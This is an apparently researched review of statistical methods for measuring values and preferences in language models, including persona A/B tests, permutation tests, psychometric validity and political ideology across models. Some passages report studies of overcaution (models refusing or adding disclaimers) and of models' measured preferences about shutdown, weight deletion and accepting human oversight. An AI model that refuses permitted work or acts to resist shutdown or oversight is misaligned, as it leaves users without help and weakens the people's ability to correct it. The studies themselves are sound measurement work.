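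Both kinds of claim occur in value research. A researcher might want to know a model's average score on Schwartz's three benevolence items exactly as printed. Each run then provides one complete score, and the number of runs is the sample size in the earlier formula for reaching a given precision. A claim that the model values benevolence goes further, because the three items are only a sample of the ways to ask about it.

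### Imaginary shoppers and fifty ways to mention sneakers

Helm and Priebe (2026) studied a different kind of dependence in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*. Market researchers have begun to ask language models to play groups of consumers and react to advertising messages. In such a study, they can vary the personas, the paraphrases of each message, and the replicates (repeated runs of the same persona with the same paraphrase).

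Helm and Priebe created 100 imaginary shoppers, each with an age, gender, occupation, income level and marital status. A shopper read a statement from "a customer" who wanted to buy a product, and answered yes or no when asked if they would be interested too. The statement had 50 paraphrases about sneakers and 25 about boots. Ten models from the Mistral 3 and Qwen 3 families answered every combination of shopper and paraphrase 20 times at temperature 1, for a total of 150,000 requests per model.

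Researchers often compare two messages with a sign test. For each persona, they subtract the share of yes answers to message B from the share for message A, then count how many personas have a positive difference. The null hypothesis is that each persona is equally likely to lean either way, independently of the others. If 35 out of 50 personas lean towards A, for example, the two-sided binomial test gives p ≈ 0.007.

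To find out how often this test produces false positives, Helm and Priebe compared sneakers with sneakers. They split the 50 sneaker paraphrases at random into two halves, labelled A and B, so any significant preference between them was an error. In their largest designs, the sign test at the 5% level made this error more than 80% of the time. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also uses the size of each persona's difference, had the same problem.

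The rates for individual models were somewhat lower in the smaller designs that Helm and Priebe list. With 50 personas, they ranged from 31% to 72%, excluding the smallest Qwen model, which answered yes to everything. With ten personas, they were at most 32%, so adding personas made the test worse.

The personas are not independent because they all read the same paraphrases. If the half labelled A happens to contain a few sentences that make the model more likely to say yes, most of the personas will lean towards A together. The sign test treats each persona as separate evidence, so even a modest correlation between them can produce many false positives. With 50 personas whose differences follow a normal distribution, the false-positive rate is about 30% at a correlation of 0.1 and about 57% at 0.3.

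Researchers studying values can make the same mistake. Suppose a researcher gives a model 200 personas to test whether it rates equality above tradition, and uses one statement for each value. If 150 personas rate equality higher, the result may depend entirely on how the two statements are worded. Adding another 200 personas would not correct for the wording.

### The sign-flip test step by step

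Helm and Priebe propose a permutation test that counts paraphrases, not personas. A permutation test compares the observed result with the results that would have been possible if the labels had no meaning. Theirs has four steps:

- Pair each paraphrase of message A with one of message B. For every pair, subtract the average share of yes answers to B from the share for A, averaging over all personas and runs.
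- Average these differences over the pairs.
- Flip the sign of each pair's difference at random, as if its A and B labels had changed places, and recalculate the average. Repeat this many times.
- The p-value is the share of recalculated averages that are at least as far from zero as the observed one.

For example, five pairs might have differences of 0.10, 0.07, 0.06, 0.04 and −0.02, with an average of 0.05. The five signs have only 2^5 = 32 possible combinations, so we can check them all instead of flipping signs at random. The average is 0.05 or more in two combinations, the observed one and the one in which all five signs are positive. It is −0.05 or less when every sign in those two is reversed. The p-value is therefore 4/32 = 0.125.

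The number of personas does not appear in this calculation. More personas make each pair's difference more precise, but the test still has only five observations.

This also sets a limit on how small the p-value can be. If all five pairs favour A, only that arrangement and its mirror image are equally extreme, and p is 2/32 = 0.0625. With M pairs, the exact two-sided p-value can never fall below 2/2^M:

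| Pairs of paraphrases | Smallest possible p |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 0.0078 |
| 12 | 0.0005 |

A study therefore needs at least six pairs to reach significance at the 5% level, and more if it tests many items. A Bonferroni correction for the 57 items of Schwartz's questionnaire requires p to be at most 0.00088, which needs at least 12 pairs for each item.

Tian (2026) ran into this limit in *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models*, where the observations were models rather than paraphrases. Seven models rated humans and AI systems on eight attributes, such as creativity and trustworthiness. All seven rated humans higher on average, so the sign-flip test gave its minimum p-value of 2/128, or 0.016. For the individual attributes, the smallest p-value after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction was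 0.0625, even though all seven models agreed on two of them. Tian relied mainly on t-tests, which can give smaller p-values with few observations because they assume a normal distribution.

### Errors in the published argument

Helm and Priebe support their test with a statistical model and three theorems. Their experiments make a good case against the sign test, but the model they print does not explain the results. It gives the log odds that persona i says yes to paraphrase j of each message as

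- message A: pᵢ + uⱼ + εᵢⱼ
- message B: pᵢ + β + uⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ is the persona's general tendency to say yes, in log odds, and uⱼ is the paraphrase's effect on all personas. εᵢⱼ is the paraphrase's additional effect on that persona, and β is the real difference between the messages. The parameter ρ is the share of the paraphrase variation that is common to all personas, and is different from the ICC in the earlier formula.

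Both messages have the same uⱼ and εᵢⱼ, so if there is no real difference between them, β is zero and their log odds are identical for every persona and paraphrase. A paraphrase that makes everyone more likely to say yes does so equally for A and B, so its effect cancels in the difference between them. Only the randomness of the runs remains, which is independent between personas and equally likely to favour either message. A sign test that leaves out personas with no difference, as is usual, is therefore valid under this model whatever the value of ρ.

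Helm and Priebe's first theorem states that the sign test rejects too often under this model whenever ρ is above zero. In the proof, they correctly note that a shared paraphrase effect makes the personas' answers correlate, but then assume that the differences between A and B must correlate too, which does not follow when the effect cancels.

The inflation occurs only if the two messages have separate paraphrase effects, say uⱼᴬ and uⱼᴮ. All the personas then share any difference between the average effects of the A and B paraphrases. This applies to the sneaker experiment, where the two halves contained different sentences. Helm and Priebe also report simulations in which the sign test fails, so their code may have drawn separate effects even though the printed equations have only one.

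The permutation test is still valid after this repair. If both sets of paraphrases come from the same pool, each pair's difference is as likely to be positive as negative, and the pairs are independent once the personas are fixed. In the experiments, the test's false-positive rate was at most 8%, which is compatible with a true rate of 5% because each rate was estimated from only 200 samples. The second theorem, that the false-positive rate exactly equals the chosen level, is too strong because the possible p-values come in steps. For example, with five pairs, the exact test at the 5% level never rejects the null hypothesis.

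A more serious problem is that the third theorem fails with five or fewer pairs. According to the theorem, with any fixed number of paraphrases, even one, the chance of detecting a real difference approaches 100% as the number of personas grows. But with one pair the p-value is always 1, and with two to five it can't go below 0.0625, so a test at the 5% level can't detect a difference however many personas there are. With six or more pairs, the theorem can hold if the paraphrase effects cancel, as they do in the printed model. If the effects are separate, adding personas cannot average them out, and only more paraphrases will bring the chance of detection close to 100%.

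It is also unclear how Helm and Priebe got their published results for five paraphrases. In the comparison of sneakers and boots with 50 personas, they report that their test detected a difference in 49% of samples for Mistral's 14-billion-parameter model and 66% for Qwen's. The exact test would have detected none. Drawing the flips at random can give a p-value slightly below the true one, but with 1,000 flips a true value of 0.0625 would come out at 0.05 or less only about 6% of the time. The experiments may have used few flips or a slightly different procedure, such as shuffling all ten paraphrases between the two messages, which allows 252 arrangements instead of 32.

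Researchers can also make the printed model closer to the truth by using the same sentence frame for both messages. "I'd like to buy a pair of" can end in sneakers or boots, and any effect of the frame that does not depend on the product cancels out. Helm and Priebe's first two paraphrases match in this way, but many of the others do not. In a value study, a researcher could use each template once for equality and once for tradition, then apply the sign-flip test to the differences within templates. Some templates may still suit one value better than the other, so several are necessary.

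### Dividing a budget between paraphrases and runs

Suppose a researcher can afford T requests and divides them among several paraphrases, with R runs of each. If V_b is the variance between paraphrases and V_w the variance between runs of the same paraphrase, the variance of the overall average is

(R × V_b + V_w) / T

*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives a formula of this form for a different measure. With a fixed number of requests, the variance is lowest when R is 1, so the paper concludes that researchers should use as many different prompts as possible and run each once.

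The gain depends on the ICC between paraphrases. With 1,000 requests about one item, the effective sample sizes are:

| Paraphrases × runs | ICC 0.17 | ICC 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 200 × 5 | 595 | 266 |
| 50 × 20 | 236 | 71 |
| 20 × 50 | 107 | 29 |

Nobody will write 1,000 good paraphrases of one statement, however. A paraphrase takes time to write and check, while another run costs almost nothing. If a new paraphrase costs as much as c runs, the best number of runs per paraphrase is

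R = √(c × V_w / V_b) = √(c × (1 − ICC) / ICC)

When a paraphrase costs as much as 100 runs, this gives about 7 runs per paraphrase at an ICC of 0.69 and 22 at an ICC of 0.17. Because R grows with the square root of that cost, even a very expensive paraphrase rarely justifies hundreds of runs.

Helm and Priebe's experiments agree with this, although the results for five paraphrases are subject to the doubts above. With 50 personas, their test detected a difference between sneakers and boots in the following shares of samples:

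| Model | 5 paraphrases × 5 runs | 5 paraphrases × 20 runs | 20 paraphrases × 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 8B | 16% | 16% | 67% |
| Mistral 14B | 49% | 49% | 100% |
| Qwen 14B | 66% | 67% | 100% |
| Qwen 32B | 28% | 29% | 90% |

Quadrupling the number of paraphrases made a large difference, while quadrupling the number of runs made practically none. Increasing the personas from 10 to 50 had mixed effects. With 20 paraphrases, for example, the rate rose from 49% to 67% for Mistral 8B but fell from 42% to 35% for the 3-billion-parameter version. In simulations of eight ways to divide the budget, the best used ten paraphrases for every persona and every replicate.

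Studies closer to values also suggest that answers vary more with wording than between repeated runs. Tian split the repeated runs into two halves and calculated how much higher each model rated humans or AI systems on each attribute. Results from the two halves correlated at 0.98, whereas results from two different wordings correlated at 0.53 on average. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026), in which models sorted value statements, found that three to five runs were enough for fairly stable estimates of how values relate to each other. But GPT-5.1's average value profiles under different paraphrases had a rank correlation of only 0.10 at temperature zero and 0.30 at temperature 0.7.

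When a claim concerns a general tendency, the choice of questionnaire items usually matters more than the choice of paraphrases. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) used a small pilot on the knowledge test MMLU to estimate how much each source contributed to the variance, then calculated which additional requests would reduce the error most. Psychologists call this calculation a D-study. Differences between items made up 80% of the variance, so it was best to add items until all 200 were in use, and then add different prompts. This roughly halved the error. Items run out sooner with a value questionnaire, because adding new ones to Schwartz's 57 would make the scores harder to compare with published human scores. That leaves mainly paraphrases and option orders to vary.

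With only one run per paraphrase, the researcher can't separate the variance between paraphrases from the variance between runs. A reasonable plan is to start with ten paraphrases, run each five times with the order of the options balanced, and calculate the ICC from these 50 answers. The formula then gives the number of runs for the main study. For a single item, this might mean 20 to 30 paraphrases with two to ten runs each, depending on how long the paraphrases take to write. A claim about companies would also require testing more models.

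These calculations assume that the paraphrases are a fair sample of the ways to ask the question, and such a sample is hard to get by asking a model for fifty paraphrases. The sneaker paraphrases, which a Mistral model wrote and checked, include both "I'm considering buying sneakers" and "I'm considering buying a pair of sneakers". Near-copies like these add little more information than running the same sentence again, so a study that uses them for a value item will overstate how well the answer survives rewording. Another paraphrase in the list is about running shoes, which some shoppers would consider a different product. If a paraphrase of a value item changes the meaning in this way, a model may change its answer for a good reason and look unreliable.

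## Questionnaire scores compared with behaviour

A value score can stay the same under new wordings and option orders and still describe only how a model fills in questionnaires. People who use such scores usually want to know how the model behaves elsewhere, for example whether a model that rejects sexist statements also writes fair references for women. Psychologists say that a test has predictive validity if its scores correspond to behaviour outside the test. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) looked for predictive validity in three established tests and found it in none.

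### How steadily the models answered

The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory has 22 statements. Some are hostile ("Women are too easily offended") and others are patronising, such as the statement that men should cherish and protect women. The Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale has eight questions, including whether Black people would be as well off as white people if they tried harder. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 30 items about care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and purity. Seventeen models, from Gemma 3 1B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered each item five times, with each item in a separate prompt.

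Jung and colleagues then repeated the tests with one change at a time. They reworded the items with GPT-5 and corrected the results by hand, reversed the answer options, or replaced the colon after "Your answer" with a question mark. Their measure of consistency is the share of answers that stayed exactly the same. These are the averages of the published figures for the 17 models:

| Test | Reworded items | Reversed options | Changed punctuation |
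|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Racism | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Moral foundations | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.88 |

The researchers call the reliability of all three tests moderate. They consider it acceptable for reworded items but too low for reversed answer options, although both changes altered about the same number of answers. They used different standards for the two changes. Reversing the options should hardly affect a person's answers, so they expected the share of unchanged answers to be close to 1. Rewording an item can shift its meaning slightly, so they gave both versions to 144 Americans and checked whether each model fell within the human range.

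That range is so wide that a model can pass while being less consistent than almost everyone. Its lower limit is 1.5 interquartile ranges below the lower quartile, and if people's consistency followed a normal distribution, fewer than one person in 200 would fall below it.

Some answers also changed for reasons unrelated to the order of the options. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 70% of its answers about racism when the researchers reversed the options, but only 64% when they changed a punctuation mark, so random sampling probably explains many of the changes in both cases. Gemma 3 1B kept all of these answers when the punctuation changed and none when the options were reversed, as expected if it picks options by their position in the list. Repeating the original prompt unchanged would have given a baseline for how often each model's answers vary through sampling alone.

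### Agreement with other tests

A test has convergent validity if its scores correlate with those of related tests as theory predicts. Based on research on people, Jung and colleagues expected models with higher racism scores to have higher sexism scores, models that value authority more to score higher on patronising sexism, and models that value fairness more to score lower on hostile sexism. The correlations across models were all in the expected direction, at 0.47, 0.43 and −0.37 respectively.

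This is limited support. With only 17 models, the 95% intervals are roughly −0.01 to 0.78, −0.06 to 0.75 and −0.72 to 0.13, which all include zero. A model trained to reject offensive statements would also score low on both racism and sexism, however it behaves elsewhere.

Models can produce such correlations from what they have learned about people. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen gave 14 models the answers of 272 people to one psychological scale and had the models predict those people's answers to six others. The predicted answers reproduced the correlations between scales found in the people's own answers, but exaggerated them.

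### Letters, neighbourhoods and advice

Jung and colleagues compared each test with a task that resembles ordinary use. They left out one model, Centaur, because it did not follow the instructions well enough.

- For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for 24 women and 24 men with the same ages and occupations. The score measures how much more often stereotypically male words, such as "ambitious", appear in the men's letters and stereotypically female ones, such as "warm", in the women's.
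- For racism, white and Black users moving to one of ten American cities asked for five neighbourhoods from a list of 20. The score is the difference in average prosperity between the neighbourhoods recommended to each group.
- For morality, the models gave advice on 227 dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor work. GPT-4o judged whether the advice favoured the moral foundation in question, and matched human judgements in 88% of a sample of 100.

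If the tests were valid in this sense, models with higher test scores would also have higher task scores. The correlations for sexism and racism were negative, so models that looked less prejudiced on the questionnaires tended to treat the groups more unequally in the tasks. The correlations for the moral foundations were negative or weakly positive.

The tasks have problems too. The list of "communal" words, which are supposed to be stereotypically female, includes "him" and "her" but not "his". Because "her" corresponds to both "him" and "his", two letters that are identical except for the pronouns would count as stereotyped.

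Suppose a 300-word letter about a woman has 22 communal words, made up of twelve uses of "her", nine of them possessive, and ten other words. The same letter about a man has 13. The odds ratio for this category is (22/278)/(13/287), or about 1.75. Averaging this with four categories that show no difference gives a score of 1.15, where 1 is neutral. The 16 models scored between 1.42 and 1.75, so if the researchers counted the words as listed, grammar could account for a noticeable part of every score.

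The housing task partly measures knowledge, because a model can steer Black users to poorer neighbourhoods only if it has learned which ones are poorer. Gemma 3 1B scored 0.01, close to perfect equality, but it may know little about the cities. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the score rose from 0.86 for the 7-billion-parameter model to 3.21 for the 72-billion-parameter one. Larger models also tended to score lower for racism on the questionnaire, so size alone could produce a negative correlation between the two scores. The unequal recommendations are a serious problem whatever the reason, but comparing models of similar size would be a better test of the questionnaire.

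### How far noise lowers a correlation

A low correlation between a test and a task can also arise because one or both are noisy. Suppose each measured score is a true score plus a random error, and the errors are independent of each other and of the true scores. The errors add to the variance of the scores but not to their covariance. Since a correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, it shrinks:

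observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

This is called attenuation. If the reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.7, two measures of perfectly related traits will correlate at only √0.42, or about 0.65. Dividing an observed correlation by this ceiling gives an estimate of the true one:

| Observed correlation | Corrected for reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7 |
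|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 0.30 | 0.46 |
| 0.10 | 0.15 |
| −0.30 | −0.46 |

An observed correlation of 0.30 may therefore understate a reasonably strong relationship, but a correlation of 0.10 remains small after the correction. This kind of noise also can't make a positive relationship look negative, although chance can in a small sample.

Jung and colleagues ran their tasks five times, so the reliability of the task scores can be roughly estimated by comparing the differences between models with the differences between runs of the same model. The estimates are about 0.99 for racism, 0.8 for sexism and between 0.7 and 0.9 for the five moral foundations. Even if the sexism questionnaire had a reliability of only 0.6, its correlation with the task scores could still reach about 0.69, so random sampling isn't a good explanation for the lack of a positive correlation.

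These estimates cover only repeated runs of the same tasks. A different test for sexism, such as shortlisting job applicants, might rank the models differently, and generating more letters would not show whether it does. The comparison also includes only 16 models, so the 95% interval around a correlation of zero extends about 0.5 in either direction.

### Responses to real people's questions

Jung and colleagues did not have people write the letters or recommend the neighbourhoods, so the tests might also fail to predict these tasks in people. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) could check this in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* because they used the Value Portrait dataset, which contains 104 real questions and dilemmas from chatbot conversations, an advice column and Reddit, each with five possible responses. In earlier research, 681 people had rated how similar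 each response was to their own thinking and completed short questionnaires about Schwartz's values and the Big Five personality traits. A response counts as expressing tradition, for example, if people who score higher on tradition identify with it more.

Song and colleagues calculated how probable each response was under eight open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters. They averaged the log-probabilities of responses that express the same value to rank ten values for each model. They compared each ranking with those from a 40-item and a 21-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire, and did the same for personality.

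| Rankings compared | Average rank correlation, values | Average rank correlation, personality |
|---|---|---|
| Longer and shorter questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Responses and longer questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Responses and shorter questionnaire | 0.28 | 0.11 |

In all eight models, the two questionnaires agreed with each other on values better than they agreed with the responses. The personality rankings are much less informative, because five traits can easily fall into a similar or opposite order by chance.

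People's questionnaire scores did predict which responses they identified with. This was also true of participants whose data Song and colleagues had not used to decide what the responses express. The weak agreement in models therefore can't be due simply to an unsuitable set of responses.

Attenuation from measurement error is not a convincing explanation either. If we treat the 0.74 correlation between the two questionnaires as the reliability of one of them, perfectly matching values would correlate at 0.31 only if the rankings from the responses had a reliability of 0.13, which would make them almost pure noise.

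This comparison could, however, contain a systematic error. Every additional token lowers a text's total log-probability, so a long response looks less probable than a short one regardless of its values. Song and colleagues repeated the analysis with the average log-probability per token, and the gap remained. But some texts are also harder to predict word by word, and the responses that express different values come from partly different scenarios. A value could rank low because people expressed it in unusual language. In all eight models, power ranked higher and hedonism lower than in the longer questionnaire, which could be due to a shared tendency of the models or a feature of the texts. Subtracting the average log-probability of all five responses to the same question would remove at least the differences between scenarios.

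Song and colleagues also suggest that questionnaire profiles look orderly because the items practically name the value they measure, so a model can recognise it and give matching, socially desirable answers. When they reworded the items to make the value less obvious, the models answered items about the same value less consistently. Demographic personas changed the questionnaire answers in ways that resembled human differences, but did not change the response probabilities in those ways. The well-formed circles of values that Rozen and colleagues produced with persona prompts may therefore be weak evidence of how the same prompts would change a model's ordinary replies.

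### A questionnaire written for models

Perhaps questionnaires fail because they were written for people. A model has no colleagues to be loyal to, but it can refuse too many requests or add too many disclaimers. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about such tendencies and gave each one 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers. He found five groups of items whose answers tended to vary together across models, and named them responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The resulting scales have excellent internal consistency by the usual standards, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93 for each, calculated across models rather than runs.

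To measure behaviour, the 25 models each answered 20 everyday prompts five times, giving 2,500 responses. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of these responses on the same five traits, and three language models rated all of them. The human and machine ratings correlated at 0.51 on average across the 25 models. The 25 models' descriptions of themselves correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18.

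| Trait | Self-description and human ratings (95% interval) | Reliability of human ratings | Correlation corrected for attenuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 (−0.21 to 0.46) | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Deference | −0.10 (−0.54 to 0.23) | 0.31 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 (−0.49 to 0.16) | 0.62 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.10 (−0.33 to 0.47) | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 (−0.18 to 0.70) | 0.31 | 0.71 |

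Models' self-reported verbosity correlated only modestly with human ratings (0.40), but those ratings are so noisy that attenuation would have limited the correlation to about 0.55 even with perfect self-knowledge. The self-reports may therefore be quite a good guide to how wordy people find a model, although they hardly correlated with the number of words the models wrote (0.12).

The correction makes the estimate larger but no more certain. If we divide the upper ends of the intervals by the same ceilings, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.7 for responsiveness and boldness and 0.4 for deference, but only about 0.2 for guardedness. The guardedness result is the best evidence of a real gap between self-description and behaviour, because people could see differences in caution fairly reliably and the models' self-descriptions did not match them. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance,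 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

The average over the five traits is also more informative than most of the single results. Its upper limit of 0.18 corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.3, so the self-descriptions can't predict behaviour well in general. But the behaviour comes from only 20 prompts, four for each trait, and other prompts might produce a different ranking.

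Using language models as judges can hide the gap between questionnaire scores and behaviour. On responsiveness, self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with language models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. The difference is just significant (p = 0.042), in a single test with no correction for multiple testing. If it is real, researchers who use only language models as judges may find a questionnaire valid because the judges and the models answering it share an idea of what a good assistant looks like.

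Contreras also wrote 60 of the items as short scenarios with four possible actions. The models' rankings on these items were unrelated to their rankings on the agree/disagree items about the same tendencies (average correlation −0.07). The agree/disagree items therefore failed to predict answers to another kind of item, even before any comparison with behaviour.

### The same preference through five instruments

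Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, measured how much such differences in method matter. He chose 15 outcomes that could affect a model, including shutdown, criticism, repetitive work and the loss of memory between conversations, and asked eight models about all of them with five instruments:

- a forced choice between two outcomes
- a prediction of which of the two the model would choose
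- a task in which the model collects points at an increasing cost, with the cost in numbers
- the same task with the cost in words
- a request for an exchange rate between outcomes

He repeated everything five times. Three models, including Claude Opus 4.8, gave too few usable answers, so the main analysis covers the other five.

Hung divided the variance in the standardised scores into parts. Differences in how models rate the outcomes matter most for comparing them. Some of these differences hold across instruments (variance 0.0279), while others change with the instrument (0.1963). Those that change with the instrument make up 87.6% of the combined variance. To check that noise alone would not produce such a figure, Hung simulated 200 studies in which the instrument made no difference. The share averaged 27.8% and never exceeded 44.2%.

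The same variances show how well a study would reproduce the differences between models if someone repeated it with new instruments. The generalisability coefficient for I instruments with R runs each is

G = 0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/I + 0.3279/(I × R))

where 0.3279 is the variance between runs. G works like a reliability, with 1 as the best value.

| Instruments | Runs with each | G |
|---|---|---|
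| 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.52 |
| 38 | 5 | 0.80 |

With one instrument, G could not exceed 0.12, however many runs were added. A single paraphrase imposes the same limit, but a new instrument is much harder to write than a new paraphrase.

These figures concern differences between models, so they don't show that 87.6% of a model's preferences come from the questionnaire. The five models in the main analysis were very similar, with average ratings that correlated at 0.62 to 0.95, so there was little difference for any instrument to measure. The models may well share preferences that are more stable than the differences between them. For ranking the 15 outcomes within a single model, the variances in Hung's analysis imply a G of about 0.65 with five instruments and 0.80 with about 11.

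Even the shared order depends on the method. Averaged over all the models, the forced choices and the predictions of those choices ordered the outcomes almost identically (a correlation of 0.99), and the two points tasks agreed well (0.86). But the forced choices correlated at only 0.01 with the numerical points task and −0.29 with the verbal one. Hung had to write part of the verbal task himself and warns that if he got its direction wrong, that could explain the negative correlation. Researchers who compare two similar instruments may conclude that a preference is robust when a third would give a conflicting result.

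The comparisons with behaviour have the same weakness. Writing reference letters is one way to measure sexism, and a questionnaire is another. A low correlation between them shows that we can't use one to predict the other. To tell which is the exception, a researcher would need several behavioural tasks and some evidence that their results agree.

### Stated positions as a subject in themselves

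Questionnaires are still useful, because what a model says about a value question can matter in its own right. People ask chatbots whether inheritance is fair or whether women exaggerate problems at work, and the reply may influence them even if the model would write fair references. A researcher making a claim about such replies doesn't need to show that the scores predict anything else. Contreras similarly recommends his own scales for studying how training shapes a model's description of itself, not for predicting what it will do.

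The defence works only if researchers keep to the narrower claim. A low score on the sexism inventory can reasonably be summarised as "this model rejects sexist statements when asked about them". Reporting that the model "is not sexist" could lead a company to use it for hiring without checking its decisions. Jung and colleagues suspect that blunt statements about women or minorities trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter does not. If so, a low score may accurately describe how the model answers such statements but be a poor reason to trust it on other tasks.

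A claim about stated positions also has to cover the ways people actually ask. The models Röttger and colleagues tested often took one side in multiple choice and the other in free text, so a model may not have a single stated position. Hung's results for individual outcomes suggest that this varies by question. Differences between models in their willingness to accept human oversight were largely the same across the five instruments (G = 0.89). For the deletion of a model's weights, the loss of memory between conversations and the option to leave a distressing conversation, G was zero.

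## Nineteen models and the ideology of their makers

In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to describe political figures, as an ordinary user might, instead of giving them a questionnaire. They then measured how favourable the descriptions were. Models from different countries and companies favoured different kinds of figures, and the researchers concluded that a model's ideology reflects the worldview of its creators. The study covers nearly 4,000 figures but far fewer makers, and some of the comparisons include only one model from the company in question.

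### Descriptions of 3,991 political figures

The figures come from Pantheon, a database of famous people compiled from Wikipedia. Buyl and colleagues kept people who were born after 1850, were alive in 1920 or later, and had a Wikipedia summary in all six official languages of the United Nations (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish). They included activists and diplomats automatically, but politicians, writers and others only if they were well known enough.

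The researchers first gave a model a simple prompt such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden". In a new conversation, they showed the same model its description, attributed to "someone", and asked it to rate the writer's probable opinion of the person described, from very negative to very positive. They started a new conversation because models were then less likely to refuse to give a rating. They converted the ratings to numbers from 0 to 1.

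The models did this in each language they officially support, and the researchers treated every combination of model and language as a separate respondent. They report 77 respondents and 307,307 responses, which is exactly one response per respondent and figure. The researchers chose the wording that produced the fewest invalid answers and used it for all the main results, so those results can't show how much another wording would have changed the answers.

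GPT-4o then compared each description with the person's Wikipedia summary. The researchers dropped 14.26% of the responses because the two didn't match or the model had refused to answer. This is sensible quality control, but it also removes some of the most direct evidence of the makers' choices. For example, Google's content filter blocked Gemini's description of Jeffrey Epstein, and YandexGPT referred the user to a web search when prompted about Hunter Biden. The companies probably chose to restrict such answers, whereas a slightly warmer description of an activist could have many causes.

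Each model also judges its own text, so its ratings reflect both how favourably it writes and how generously it rates. If two models write equally favourable descriptions of trade unionists but one rates such descriptions more generously, their scores will differ although users would see no difference. Buyl and colleagues considered having every model rate every description, which would help separate the two effects, but decided against it because of the cost and the more complicated analysis.

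### Sixty-one tags and two main axes

To find out what kinds of figures each model favoured, the researchers had GPT-4 tag the figures using their English Wikipedia summaries. They adapted the 61 tags from the Manifesto Project, which codes the manifestos of political parties. For instance, one tag marks support for the European Union and another marks opposition to it. Each respondent had 61 average scores, one for each tag.

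Principal component analysis finds the directions in which such sets of scores differ most. The first component accounted for 54.7% of the variance and ran from what the researchers call progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. The second accounted for 11.3% and ran from criticism of China to support for a multipolar, free-market world order. Gemini was close to the progressive end of the first component. Jais, from the United Arab Emirates, and Silma, from Saudi Arabia, were at the conservative end.

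On average, Western models were relatively favourable to figures associated with human rights, equality and minority groups, and models from Arab countries were relatively unfavourable to them. The researchers also compared four Chinese models answering in Chinese with six American models answering in English. The American models were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the figures the Chinese models favoured more were mostly Soviet, Russian, North Korean and Chinese leaders.

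Models from the same country also differed. Among the American models, Gemini favoured figures with progressive tags, while xAI's Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Among the Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to figures who stood for sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's Wenxiaoyan was more favourable to those who stood for central planning.

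### What the confidence intervals cover

Buyl and colleagues calculate their intervals in two ways. When they compare the Chinese and American groups on a single figure, they have only ten scores, four from one group and six from the other. They bootstrap the interval, drawing new groups of four and six from these scores 10,000 times. This treats the models as the sample, which is appropriate for a claim about countries.

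However, four models are very few for this method. If all four Chinese models rate an activist as negative and all six American models rate him as positive, every new draw gives the same difference and the interval has no width, even though a fifth Chinese model might have rated him differently.

To increase statistical power when comparing companies, the researchers use tags instead of single figures. To compare Gemini with the other American models, they take each figure's score from Gemini and subtract the average score from the others. They then use a Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances, to check whether these differences are larger for figures with a given tag than for figures without it. The sample now consists of political figures, so the confidence interval narrows as the number of figures grows.

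Such an interval shows whether Gemini would probably still favour environmentalists if the researchers had picked different ones, but not whether another Google model would too. Suppose Gemini scores 500 environmentalists 0.06 points higher than the other five models do, and the difference varies between them with a standard deviation of 0.15. The standard error is 0.15/√500, or about 0.007, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.07. But if models' average scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.05 for reasons unrelated to their makers, the standard error for comparing one model with five is at least 0.05 × √(1 + 1/5), or about 0.055. The interval then runs from about −0.05 to 0.17, so the data would be compatible with no difference between Google and the other makers.

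Errors in the tags also affect these comparisons. The researchers checked some tags by hand but did not validate them systematically. In the preprint of the same name, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) wrote that tagging errors reduce the statistical significance of the findings. In the journal version, they wrote that the errors do not, because all the models are compared on the same tags. The preprint was closer to the truth for random errors, which make real differences harder to detect even though they affect all models alike. If a model favours real environmentalists by 0.10 points but one in five figures with that tag is not one, the measured difference falls to about 0.08.

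### Relabelling the models

A permutation test like the one for paraphrases can also use models as the unit. The researcher reassigns the labels "Chinese" and "American" among the ten models instead of flipping signs. There are 210 ways to assign the labels.

For example, the six American models might give a group of dissidents average scores of 0.80, 0.78, 0.76, 0.75, 0.74 and 0.70, and the four Chinese models 0.72, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50. Only swapping the labels of the models that scored 0.72 and 0.70 would give the "Chinese" group a lower average. That labelling and the real one are two of the 210 possible labellings, so the one-sided p is about 0.0095. If all four Chinese models had scored below all six American ones, p would be 1/210, or about 0.005, the smallest possible value.

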